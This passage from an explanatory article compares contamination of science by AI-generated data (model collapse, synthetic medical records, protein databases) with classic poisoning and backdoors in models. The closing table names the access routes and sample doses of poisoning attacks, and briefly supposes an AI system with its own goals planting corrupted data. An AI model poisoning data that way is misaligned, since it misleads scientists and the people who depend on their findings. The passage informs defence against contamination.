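and this sum grows without limit, though very slowly. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that choosing samples in a biased way can speed collapse up.

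Medical records may be at particular risk because hospitals increasingly use AI to write them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) generated more than 800,000 synthetic records, reports and images without human verification. The models' descriptions became more generic but remained confident. Doctors who did not know the records' origin judged them clinically useless after two generations.

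Protein databases are in a better position because the Protein Data Bank keeps its experimental structures, and developers can give these extra weight in training, as SeedFold's developers did. This works only while the labels that distinguish experimental structures from predicted ones are accurate.

### Compared with classic poisoning

The greatest difference is that a scientist who doubts a measurement can often repeat it, even if that takes years, while a developer who suspects a backdoor has to guess what the trigger might be. On the other hand, AI-generated data enter science through routine work, whereas an attacker has to get poison past a developer's filters.

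| | Classic poisoning | AI-generated scientific data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who chooses the poison for its effect | Often nobody; sometimes a dishonest researcher or an outsider; an AI system with its own goals is a hypothesis |
| Access | Web pages, contractors' examples, user feedback | Databases, analysis scripts, published papers |
| Victim | A model and its users | Scientists, later models and people who depend on the findings |
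| Dose | A few hundred samples for some backdoors; much more for a claim that clean data contradict | Usually a substantial share of the evidence; less where honest data are scarce or scientists select extremes |
| Available check | Filters, scanners and provenance records | Provenance records, raw data and repeated measurements, which are quick for a crystal and slow for a long-term study |
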